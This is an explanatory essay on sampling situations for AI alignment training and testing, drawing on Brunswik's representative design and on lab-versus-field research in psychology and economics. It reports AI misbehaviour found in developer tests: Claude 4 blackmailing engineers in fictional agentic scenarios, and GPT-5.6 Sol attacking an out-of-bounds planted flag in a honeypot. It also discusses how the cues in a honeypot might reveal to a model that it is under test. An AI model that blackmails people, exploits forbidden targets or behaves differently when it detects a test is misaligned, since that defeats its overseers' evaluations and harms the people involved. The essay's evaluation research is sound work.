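# Representative sampling of situations for alignment training and testing

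## What is a representative sample of situations, and what is used instead?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put them in situations to train them to behave well and to test them before release. A *situation* is everything available to a model when it acts: its instructions, the conversation so far, the tools it can call and the files it can read. People who use a released model supply a vast number of situations, most of them ordinary. But researchers invent most of the situations used in training and testing, or have other models invent them.

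Training and testing on invented situations raises two questions. The first is whether good behaviour that a model learns in these situations carries over to real use. The second is whether the failure rates that developers measure in them predict the rates in real use. The answers can differ. A model may behave well in real use even though its tests overstate how often each remaining fault occurs, and tests may accurately predict that a model will behave badly.

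### How a model gets its behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A pretrained model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's advice. Post-training is meant to give it a consistent way of treating users, which it lacks after pretraining.

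The simplest method is fine-tuning on example replies. The developer collects transcripts in which an assistant answers as the developer would wish, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers to a task, a grader (which may be a fixed program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds another method, training on documents that resemble pretraining text, such as model-written stories about AI systems that act admirably.

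These methods usually rely on a written description of the behaviour the developer wants. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the intended values and conduct. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses the text in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company teaches the Spec by taking the model through many varied examples of how its principles apply.

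A principle such as honesty therefore reaches the model largely through particular cases, and no developer can list every case in which a model might go wrong. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the material meant to make them harmless was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. But Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests where it acted on its own with tools, and Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of tool use in the training material was largely responsible.

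### How developers test it

A test needs a situation, a response from the model and a verdict on the response. There are often many thousands of responses, so the verdict commonly comes from an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares transcripts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models as the judge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use.

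Some tests contain a *honeypot*, an invented situation that tempts the model to misbehave. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which the model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden "flag". The testers took the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in the surrounding test machinery, where it was easier to reach but out of bounds. The model should leave that flag alone even if its legitimate attempts keep failing. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted services in unusually hard exercises provide limited evidence about other tasks.

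In an *automated audit*, one model plays the user and the environment while the developer observes how another responds. Anthropic runs about 4,100 such sessions on each model, starting from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. An investigator model builds a situation from a description. It can write the tested model's standing instructions, speak as the user, invent tools and make up their results, or rewind the conversation and try another approach. An LLM judge then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Almost every transcript gets a score on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also counts towards the averages for sexual content and political propaganda. The absolute scores therefore partly reflect the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them hard to interpret and uses them mainly to compare models.

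### Where the situations come from

The *deployment distribution* is the set of situations that arise when a model is in real use, together with how often each occurs. A sample of situations is representative if each kind appears in it about as often as in the deployment distribution. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called for similar sampling of situations in experiments on people.

A representative sample lets a test estimate how often the model fails in real use. If situation s occurs with frequency p(s) in real use and the model fails in it with probability f(s), the failure rate in use is the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all situations. A test that draws situations with frequencies q(s) estimates the sum of q(s) × f(s) instead. The two sums are equal if q equals p, or if the model fails equally often in every situation, which no one expects. Otherwise, they are equal only by chance.

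A model's deployment distribution differs between products and changes over time. OpenAI's engineers give a coding agent different work than the public does, so OpenAI treats results from its internal traffic primarily as evidence about internal risk.

Developers write situations by hand, have models write them, pick real ones for being difficult, severe or adversarial, or draw real ones at random. According to Williams and colleagues, pre-release tests across the industry generally combine the first three methods.

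An *imagined scenario* is a situation that a researcher or a model writes for training or testing instead of taking it from real use. Writing scenarios by hand suits dangers that nobody has yet met in use, or that no one would want to wait for. The writer can also put the temptation where the model's response will reveal the most. Anthropic gives this as the advantage of scenarios that do not come from the distribution of real deployments, but concedes that they may not unfold as real ones would. Writing by hand is also slow and covers only what the writers thought of.

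Models can write scenarios faster than people can. For one training experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. An LLM judge then discarded the transcripts in which the assistant acted unethically, which left about 10,000 for fine-tuning. Models can also play the user in a conversation. In OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm, simulated users respond to what the tested model says, so the tests can reveal problems that emerge only over a long exchange. Models can produce many scenarios and many variations on a chosen theme, but how often a divorce or a broken printer comes up depends on the instructions and the tendencies of the model that wrote them, not on how often real users bring it up.

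The other two ways start from *production conversations*, which are the developer's recorded exchanges between real users and a released model. Testers often pick the ones that caused trouble. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error. The wording and context are real, and the developer can see whether a known weakness is shrinking. But the failure rates are high because testers chose conversations that had gone wrong, and OpenAI states that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

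Picking troublesome cases also biases comparisons between models. If testers choose cases because an old model failed on them, a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would look like an improvement. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to score worse on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because attacker models had developed the prompts against those models.

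Random sampling avoids this. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took a uniform sample of user messages from ChatGPT, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. Nobody has to guess which situations will cause failures, and the share of bad replies can serve directly as a forecast. But the sample can only include records that the developer can use. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models, along with business accounts, temporary chats, access through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with file attachments, so the sample misses any differences in how people behave there.

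The larger weakness of random sampling is that it tends to miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour occurring less than once in 200,000 messages. It recommends targeted tests for rare and severe risks, and random real conversations for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

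The two kinds of test can produce very different rates. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym honeypot and on 54,218 coding tasks replayed from its own staff's use. The model attacked the planted flag in 55.4% of honeypot runs, while the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of the replayed tasks. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The honeypot figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in everyday use, and the replayed tasks don't show that it can be trusted near an unguarded shortcut.

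### A worked example

Suppose 98% of real use is ordinary requests and 2% is crises, such as a user thinking of suicide. Model A fails in 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of crises. Model B fails in 0.3% of ordinary requests and 3% of crises. The developer tests both on a set that is half ordinary requests and half crises, because crises matter and a test with very few of them would give little information about how the models perform in them.

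| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in ordinary requests | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Failures in crises | 5% | 3% |
| Failure rate on the half-and-half test | 2.55% | 1.65% |
| Failure rate in real use | 0.198% | 0.354% |

A fails about one and a half times as often as B on the test, but B fails nearly twice as often as A in real use. Each model behaves the same way in a given kind of situation in both cases, and only the mix of situations differs. The test overstates both failure rates, as a careful reader might expect, but it also ranks the models in the wrong order.

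Which model fails less often overall depends on the share of situations that are crises. A's overall failure rate is 0.1% plus 4.9 percentage points times that share, and B's is 0.3% plus 2.7 points times it. A therefore fails less often when crises make up less than one eleventh of situations, about 9%, and B fails less often when they make up more. This qualifies Anthropic's advice to use audit scores for comparing models. If one model does better in every kind of situation, the ranking is the same for any mix of scenarios. If each model does better in some kinds, the ranking depends partly on the mix.

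The half-and-half test is still much better than a random sample for judging how each model handles a crisis. Only about 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn situations would be crises, and A would be expected to fail in one of them. A half-and-half test of the same size contains 500 crises, with about 25 failures for A and 15 for B. Averaging the two kinds of situation equally gives a misleading total, but a developer who reports them separately and knows how common each is in real use can correct it by reweighting.

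Even the corrected total counts all failures equally. In 100,000 real situations, A would fail 98 times in ordinary requests and 100 times in crises, while B would fail 294 times in ordinary requests and 60 times in crises. B would fail 156 more times overall, with 196 more failures in ordinary requests and 40 fewer in crises. It would still do less harm than A if a botched answer to a suicidal user is more than 4.9 times (196/40) as bad as a botched ordinary answer. Records of real use can supply the frequencies, but the developer has to decide how much worse one failure is than another.

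## Why did Egon Brunswik want situations sampled as people are?

The case for sampling situations comes from experimental psychology. Egon Brunswik trained in Vienna in the 1920s and later studied perception at Berkeley. He saw that his colleagues took care to test enough people but picked by hand the few situations they tested them in. They could use statistics to judge how far a result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold in other situations.

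### Many judges, few faces

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) collected examples of research on judging intelligence from appearance that used many judges but few people to judge. One study had 63 judges rate 12 children, another had 274 judges rate 12 children, and a third had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In the most extreme example, a newspaper reported that a crowd could not tell a railway president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. A psychologist had cited the report as proof that judging people by their looks is futile, even though the crowd had seen only two men.

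The imbalance matters because each kind of generalisation has its own margin of error. In one of Brunswik's experiments, 25 students rated photographs of 46 army trainees for intelligence and likability. Within individual judges, the two ratings correlated at .57 on average, with a standard error of .04 for generalising to other judges. After he averaged the judges' ratings, the correlation was .62, with a standard error of .09 for generalising to other faces. The second error comes from the usual approximation, (1 − r²)/√N, where r is the correlation and N is the number of photographs. With 12 photographs it would have been about .18, and adding judges would not have reduced it.

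Brunswik thought that sampling situations properly might matter more than sampling people properly, since people are probably more alike than situations are.

### Why the cues should stay together

The standard method was *systematic design*, in which the experimenter varies one or a few factors in regular steps and holds everything else constant, so that any change in the response must come from those factors. In Brunswik's alternative, *representative design*, the experimenter defines a population of situations, draws a sample from it and lets the factors vary together as they normally do. The experimenter then separates their effects with statistical methods such as partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together after accounting for a third.

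Brunswik left the factors together because of his theory of perception. People often need to know something that they cannot observe directly, so they rely on *cues*, observable signs that are only partly reliable. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. The judge can see the charge, the defendant's age and the strength of his ties to the community, but none of these shows for certain whether he will abscond.

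Brunswik drew this as a lens. Lines spread out from the hidden fact to the cues, as light spreads from an object, and come together again in the person's judgement. Three correlations describe the process:

- A cue's *ecological validity* is its correlation with the fact.
- Its *utilisation* is its correlation with the judgement.
- *Achievement* is the correlation between the judgement and the fact.

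Cues also correlate with one another, so people can substitute one for another. A judge who has no information about a defendant's community ties may go by his age if she believes the two are related. Brunswik called this substitution *vicarious functioning* and considered it essential to coping with an uncertain world.

An experiment that isolates one cue can give a badly wrong estimate of how much that cue matters. Brunswik reanalysed a 1933 study in which Holaday asked ten people to judge the size of objects at different distances. In the scores below, 1 means people judged an object's true size regardless of distance, and 0 means they judged only by the size of its image on the retina.

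| Viewing conditions | Both eyes | One eye |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes in normal conditions | .88 | .88 |
| Cubes seen through tubes that narrowed the view | .81 | .79 |
| Cubes in twilight | .78 | .74 |
| Dim squares in a dark room, slight head movements | .75 | .52 |
| Dim squares in a dark room, head on a chin rest | .67 | .15 |

Using both eyes instead of one made no difference to size judgments in normal conditions, but it made a very large difference in the dark with the head held still. A researcher who worked only in the dark room would conclude that people need two eyes to judge size, which is true in that room but wrong almost everywhere else.

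The same mistake had practical consequences during the Second World War. Military examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods with almost no depth cue except the difference between the two eyes' views. According to Brunswik, the scores did not correlate appreciably with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aircraft.

Varying several factors at once does not solve the problem if the experimenter combines them in every possible way. Suppose young defendants in a court usually have weak community ties and older ones usually have strong ties. A fully crossed experiment would present all four combinations of age and ties equally often. Age and ties would then be uncorrelated, so a judge who inferred one from the other, as would be reasonable in court, would be wrong half the time. Crossing can also produce cases that rarely occur. Brunswik wrote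 in 1955 that an experimenter has little way of telling whether an experiment is typical or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

### A student interrupted

Brunswik tried out his method in a study published in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter accompanied a student at Berkeley and stopped her at random moments, indoors and out. Each time, she named whichever length or height was most prominent in her view and estimated its size. The experimenter made his own estimate and then measured the actual size. They recorded 174 situations, and Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the object lay at right angles to her line of sight.

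Her estimates correlated with the true sizes at .99. The largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and across such a range even errors of a factor of three or four barely lower the correlation. But it was still .95 for the 59 objects larger than ten centimetres. True size and retinal size correlated at only .14 for these objects, so she could not have done well by relying on retinal size alone.

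The sample also let Brunswik check some laboratory findings against daily life. He again found errors growing in proportion to the size judged, as Weber's law predicts, and a slight tendency to underestimate distant objects. But he found no sign of the textbook illusion that vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones. The small difference he found went the other way, though with 25 vertical and 57 horizontal extents he could not rule the illusion out. The study used many situations and one main subject, the reverse of the usual design. The experimenter's estimates were about as accurate as the subject's, which is some evidence that she was not unusual.

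### Overconfidence in quizzes

Brunswik had no direct comparison showing that representative sampling would change a well-known result. The clearest such comparison came decades later, from research on general-knowledge quizzes. In a typical quiz, people say which of two cities has more inhabitants, such as Atlanta or Baltimore, and how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, and when they say 90%, about 75%. Psychologists measured *overconfidence* as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and many took it for a flaw in human reasoning.

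In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested that the quizzes were largely to blame. A person who doesn't know the answer may reason that Atlanta has one of the world's 50 busiest airports and Baltimore does not. Among the 50 largest American cities, when only one city in a pair has such an airport, it is the larger city 60% of the time. Someone who has learned how reliable this cue is will say she is 60% sure. If the experimenter draws such pairs at random, she will be right about 60% of the time, and her confidence will be accurate.

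Now suppose that the experimenter prefers questions that mislead people and picks ten pairs, six of which the cue gets wrong. One might be Atlanta and Baltimore, where the cue favors Atlanta but Baltimore was larger. The person answering will get four right but still say that she is 60% sure, so she will be 20 points overconfident even though she reasoned exactly as before.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors tested this by giving people both kinds of quiz. Dhami and colleagues report the results:

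| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of German cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |

The difference could also be due to difficulty. The selected questions were much harder, and other research had found that people tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones. Griffin and Tversky argued for this explanation in 1992, and the table alone is not enough to rule it out.

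Juslin, Winman and Olsson addressed the objection in 2000 by pooling 130 sets of data. Hoffrage and Hertwig report in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* that overconfidence averaged 9 points in the 95 sets with selected questions and 1 point in the 35 with randomly drawn ones, each give or take 2 points. Differences in difficulty did not account for the gap. Hoffrage co-wrote the 1991 study and both of the later accounts, so he is not neutral, but Juslin's group had independently predicted and found the same pattern.

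Hindsight bias, the belief after learning an answer that one would have known it all along, also depended on how the questions were chosen. In an experiment by Winman, 14 of 20 people did better in hindsight than in foresight on selected questions, but only 3 of 20 did on randomly drawn ones.

The evidence is weaker for research on how experts weigh cues. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared experts' or consumers' judgements of representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them found differences. In one study, San Diego judges set bail in invented cases that crossed four cues, and three of the cues had a statistically detectable effect. When the researchers watched five of the judges in 105 real hearings, only one of the cues had a detectable effect.

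In another of the nine, seven livestock experts appeared to use nine to eleven cues when they rated invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. But there were 64 invented pigs and only eight photographs. Part of the difference may come from that smaller number, because a statistical analysis of eight cases can detect few cues, no matter how many the expert uses.

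### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue and the fact it indicates. The airport cue has an ecological validity whether or not anyone puts it in an experiment. Many psychologists now use the term much more broadly, to mean that an experiment resembles real life or that its results will hold there. Dhami and colleagues regret the change, partly because calling an experiment realistic leaves out how the experimenter chose its situations.

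Representativeness is a property of a whole set of situations, so every situation in a set can be realistic without the set being representative. A traveller might well wonder whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger, but a quiz of selected questions, each as natural as that one, can still make people look overconfident. The same is true of imagined scenarios used to test AI models. Making each scenario more lifelike may make it harder for a model to recognise as a test, but it does not make the mix of scenarios representative.

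### Cost, causes and the choice of environment

Brunswik admitted that representative design was "a formidable task in practice". Done in full, it would need larger research projects than experimental psychologists had ever attempted, and even studying one student took what he called an almost inordinate amount of working time. Researchers who accepted his argument often did not follow it. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies of judgement in his tradition and found that 42 used invented cases. Of those, 33 crossed the cues in every combination, and only three combined them as they occur in the world.

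A deeper objection is that a representative sample may not reveal causes. If two cues nearly always occur together, a sample from life will contain few cases that separate them, which leaves partial correlation little data for estimating the effect of each. Rieskamp and Hoffrage ran into this problem in 1999 when they asked people to pick the most profitable of four companies, in order to learn which of eight decision strategies people used. With randomly drawn companies, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time on average, and each matched between 79% and 83% of people's actual choices, so the researchers could not tell the strategies apart.

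They then selected groups of companies on which the strategies disagreed. The strategies now matched between 33% and 66% of people's choices, which made it much clearer which ones people were using. But the average match fell from 81% in the random sample to 51%, so the selected groups greatly understated how well the strategies predicted ordinary choices.

Brunswik accepted part of this objection. He agreed that a systematic experiment can prove that an effect is possible under certain conditions and can rule out trivial explanations. But he denied that it could measure how much each factor contributes in daily life. Researchers can also reach general conclusions without sampling situations. If experiments uncover the mechanism behind an effect, researchers can use it to predict what will happen in new situations and then test those predictions. This works to the extent that they understand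 the mechanism.

Mixed designs partly solve both problems. Brunswik expected them to become more common, and he used them himself. In his study of the army trainees, the men varied as they naturally did, but all stood at attention in identical clothing. His student Kenneth Hammond proposed building artificial cases with the same statistical structure as real ones. For a study of how engineers judge road safety, Hammond and his co-workers described 40 highways by ten cues, most of them taken from highway department records. This approach preserves the correlations between the cues while letting researchers control how they present each case. But researchers must first find out what the correlations are, and most of the 42 studies with invented cases skipped that step.

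A researcher who samples at random must also choose which environment to sample from. Hoffrage and Hertwig tested Austrian students on pairs of randomly drawn American cities. Ten students got cities from the 72 with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten got cities from the 32 with more than 400,000. The first group was underconfident by 1.6 points and the second was overconfident by 12.1.

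Recognising a city was a better guide to its size in the broad set than in the narrow one. When students recognised only one city of a pair, it was the larger one 77.4% of the time in the broad set and 69.3% in the narrow set. The students who got the bigger cities were slightly more confident and got fewer answers right. The groups were small, but the population cutoff also matters in census figures, which involve no human subjects. When only one of two German cities has a football team in the national league, it is the larger one 90% of the time among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and 65% of the time among those with more than 300,000.

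Hoffrage and Hertwig acknowledge that they have no general solution, because every population of situations contains smaller ones and belongs to larger ones. As practical measures, they suggest choosing a small population and using all of it, such as every country in Africa, or building an artificial world and controlling what people learn there. Experimenters can also use records such as newspapers to see how often people come across each thing, or take situations from a person's own day, as Brunswik did in 1944. Unlike hand-picking situations, these methods all require experimenters to say which population the result is about.

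### The cues in a honeypot

Brunswik's argument was about people, so applying it to the testing of AI models is an inference. When one model writes a honeypot to see whether another will misbehave to protect itself, the story typically supplies a threat (the company plans to replace the model), a motive (a goal that the replacement would defeat) and an opportunity (an unguarded password or a compromising email). The writer includes all three because the temptation would be weak without them. In real use, each probably appears alone far more often than with the other two. Many coding tasks expose a password, for example, but few also involve a threat to the model.

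If the three always come together, the test cannot show which of them the model responds to. Training has the same problem. A model that learns to behave well in such stories may have learned to leave passwords alone, or only to be careful when somebody threatens to replace it. The two lessons fit the training scenarios equally well, but they lead to different behavior in an ordinary coding task with a password and no threat.

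The combination may also be a cue itself. Suppose each element appears independently in one in 100 real sessions, so all three coincide in one in a million. If one session in 10,000 is a honeypot, a model that meets all three is about 100 times as likely to be in a honeypot as in real use. In Brunswik's terms, the combination has high ecological validity as a sign of a test. If the three elements instead coincide in one in 1,000 real sessions, the odds are about ten to one that the session is real. Developers would need to look at production conversations to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

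The choice of environment is also a problem. Brunswik assumed that people's use of cues had adapted to the world they lived in. A language model has learned mostly from text, including fiction, where threat, motive and opportunity often occur together. A honeypot might therefore be unusual as office work but ordinary as a story, and the model's response could depend on which of the two the honeypot more closely resembles.

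A mixed design could separate some of these possibilities. Testers could start from real sessions and add the threat, the motive and the opportunity in all eight combinations, from none to all three. Comparing the results would show which elements change the model's behaviour.

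## How well do laboratory findings about people hold in the field?

Brunswik explained why a laboratory result might fail elsewhere, but not how often this happens. Psychologists and economists have since compared many laboratory findings with results from *the field*, meaning workplaces, schools, shops and other places where people act as they ordinarily would. Effects usually have the same direction in the field, but often differ in size. Laboratory and field results agree less for generosity and other morally relevant behaviour, the closest human parallel to what developers test in AI models.

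### Comparing effect sizes

In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 21 meta-analyses, studies that average the results of many earlier ones. Each reported laboratory and field results separately, which gave them 38 pairs of average effects on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. Laboratory and field effects correlated at .73, and the three researchers concluded that psychologists had been discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

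Such a correlation shows whether the topics with the larger effects in the laboratory also have the larger effects in the field. It says little about whether the sizes match. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Some of the 38 pairs differed a good deal, as these examples show (in standard deviations):

| Topic | Laboratory | Field |
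|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Media violence and aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Working less hard in a group | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ingratiation and how others rate the flatterer | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Difference between the sexes in helping | −0.18 | 0.27 |

In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses, measuring each effect as a correlation. After he removed one outlier, the laboratory and field effects correlated at .71, almost the same as in the earlier study. The average effect was .17 in both settings, and the average difference between them was .01. But the differences had a standard deviation of .18, so the gap for a single topic was typically about as large as the average effect. The effect changed sign between the laboratory and the field in 30 cases (14%).

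Agreement between laboratory and field effects depended heavily on the branch of psychology. The correlation was .89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and .53 in social psychology. Only 2 of 71 effects changed sign in industrial and organisational psychology, compared with 21 of 80 in social psychology. Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, quotes Mitchell's conclusion that a surprising number of laboratory findings "may turn out to be affirmatively misleading".

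Effect size explains part of the difference. Small laboratory effects changed sign in the field 22.7% of the time and large ones 2.6%, and social psychologists study more small ones. But small effects also carried over better in research on work (.53) than in social psychology (.30), so size cannot be the whole explanation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests another. Researchers who study work tend to use laboratory tasks and materials similar to those in the workplace. Social psychologists more often try to provoke the same feeling by different means, such as having people deliver blasts of noise to a stranger in place of a real assault. Many honeypots likewise use a story unlike a model's ordinary work to try to provoke its self-interest.

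Both reviews probably overstate how well a typical single laboratory experiment holds in the field. Anderson and his co-authors pointed out that averaging many studies cancels out the quirks of each, and that researchers write meta-analyses mainly about topics where the research has gone well. A developer with one newly written test has neither advantage.

### Generosity in games

Economists measure generosity with simple games played for money. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the sum. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness in ordinary economic life.

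Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that the laboratory itself produces much of the generosity. They wrote a person's utility from an action as the sum of a moral part and a money part:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of the social norm against the action, and s the degree of scrutiny. Keeping all the money raises W but lowers M, especially when somebody is watching. Raising the stakes usually makes W count for more. Laboratories combine close scrutiny with small sums, so the model predicts that people will behave better there than outside.

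Their main evidence came from an experiment with sports-card dealers that List published in 2006. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers chose which card to hand over. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not oblige them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know that they were in an experiment. There, dealers rewarded higher offers when their reputation was at risk, but higher offers brought little or no improvement in quality when a dealer believed that the buyer could not get the card graded or was unlikely to come back.

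Levitt and List also describe a study by Benz and Meier, who compared gifts to charities in an experiment with the same people's ordinary giving. The two were somewhat correlated, but people who had never given to the charities before gave them 60% of their money in the experiment.

Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, disputed the argument and the evidence in 2011. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, quote him as saying that open observation is the only one of these features laboratories cannot remove. Experimenters can raise the stakes, recruit other people and describe the task less abstractly. Camerer also reanalysed the card dealers' data with different statistical tests, and some of List's results became only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that these tests are unusual. They add that Camerer himself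 found that dealers handed over better cards in the laboratory than at the show for the same prices.

Camerer also surveyed other comparisons, and *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student term paper critical of him, reports his counts. Apart from the card dealers, he found six studies that closely matched a laboratory task to a field one, and only one gave conclusive evidence of a difference. Among looser matches, laboratory and field results agreed in more than 20 and differed sharply in two. These counts suggest that laboratory findings usually hold in the field, but a small study can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two settings agree. The student obtained the data for one of the six studies, on cheating, and found a significant difference, although Camerer had seen no reliable one.

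The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often look for different kinds of agreement between the laboratory and the field. Camerer examined whether dealers responded to higher prices in a similar way in both settings. Levitt and List mainly doubted that laboratory experiments measure levels correctly, such as the share of people who are strongly altruistic. Kessler and Vesterlund, whom Al-Ubaydli and List quote with approval, saw little or no disagreement over whether the direction of an effect carries over. If it does, a developer could use laboratory tests to learn whether a training method reduces dishonesty, but not to estimate how many dishonest replies users will receive.

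### The same people in both places

Even if a game gets the average level of generosity wrong, it could still identify the more generous people. The working paper *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested this on 363 people in London. Participants came to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the second day they played seven games, including dictator games and games of trust and cooperation. On the third they did an unrelated task, received £30 in notes and coins, and walked out into a situation the researchers had staged.

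Each person met one of five situations. A research assistant asked for help with two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes and 70% lent their phones. The share who gave money ranged from 33% for the environmental charity to 58% for the children's charity.

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Decisions in the games also correlated only weakly (no higher than .2) with how often people reported having helped others in the past. Yet people were fairly consistent from one game to the next, so the games were measuring something stable about how people play games. The published version, *On the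 external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), reaches the same conclusion.

The samples were small for this purpose. Between 44 and 73 people met each situation, and some of the game decisions had been made by only half of them. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant. But if all the true correlations had been .2, roughly a dozen of the 48 should have been significant, so the study is good evidence against even a modest general link. It is weaker evidence about generosity as a lasting trait, because researchers observed each person outside the lab only once, and someone who is usually helpful may not stop to help when late for a train. Developers can avoid this problem with AI models, since they can run the same model through thousands of situations of each kind.

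Earlier studies had more mixed results. Of those that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sorted by result in the working paper, seven found a link between a game and field behaviour, five found none and 14 had mixed findings. They suspect that this tally overstates the link, because most studies compared one game with one behaviour and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, still call the question largely unresolved. A major obstacle is that nobody has settled which behaviour the games should predict. Defenders of a game that fails to predict gifts to charity can say that it was never about charity, while a successful prediction can make the similarity seem obvious afterwards. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla examined 52 papers from leading economics journals and found 34 that named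 real settings to which the games should apply. The most common category, social and household life, appeared in only 32% of those 34. Developers of AI models could explain away a honeypot's failures in the same way unless they say in advance which behaviour in real use it should predict.

### Imagined and real dilemmas

Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared hypothetical and real moral choices in 2018. Some participants saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. They believed a machine was about to give the five a painful shock, and pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Other participants only read about the dilemma and said what they would do.

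About 16% of those who faced the cages did not press the button, while about 34% of those who imagined them said they would not press it. Participants had also answered standard written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict what they did with the mice, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

Both groups knew they were in an experiment, so being observed probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Those who only imagined the choice were more reluctant to cause harm themselves but more willing to let a greater harm happen, so their answers didn't simply make them look better. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected in 2019 that psychologists use such dilemmas to study how people reach moral judgements, not to forecast behaviour. They defend the dilemmas as a research tool but concede that people's answers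 may be poor predictors of what they will do.

### How much of the gap is due to publication?

Two bodies of research may differ for reasons unrelated to where the researchers worked. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos showed this in 2022 for *nudges*, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. They compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American units that design nudges for governments.

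Nudges reported in academic journals raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, while nudges tested in government trials raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70% of the gap. Differences between the nudges explained most of the rest.

Small samples make selection worse because their estimates vary more. Suppose that a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points and that a small trial has a standard error of 3 points. Its result will be significant only if the estimate is about 6 points or more. If journals print only significant results, every such published trial that favours the nudge will overstate the effect at least fourfold. A government that then tries the nudge will see a smaller effect, even if people respond exactly as they did in the original trial.

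The same problem affects the older comparisons of laboratory and field. Selection inflates many laboratory effects in social psychology, and *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) points out that such results may not hold even in another laboratory. Some apparent failures to carry over to the field may therefore be errors in the original estimates.

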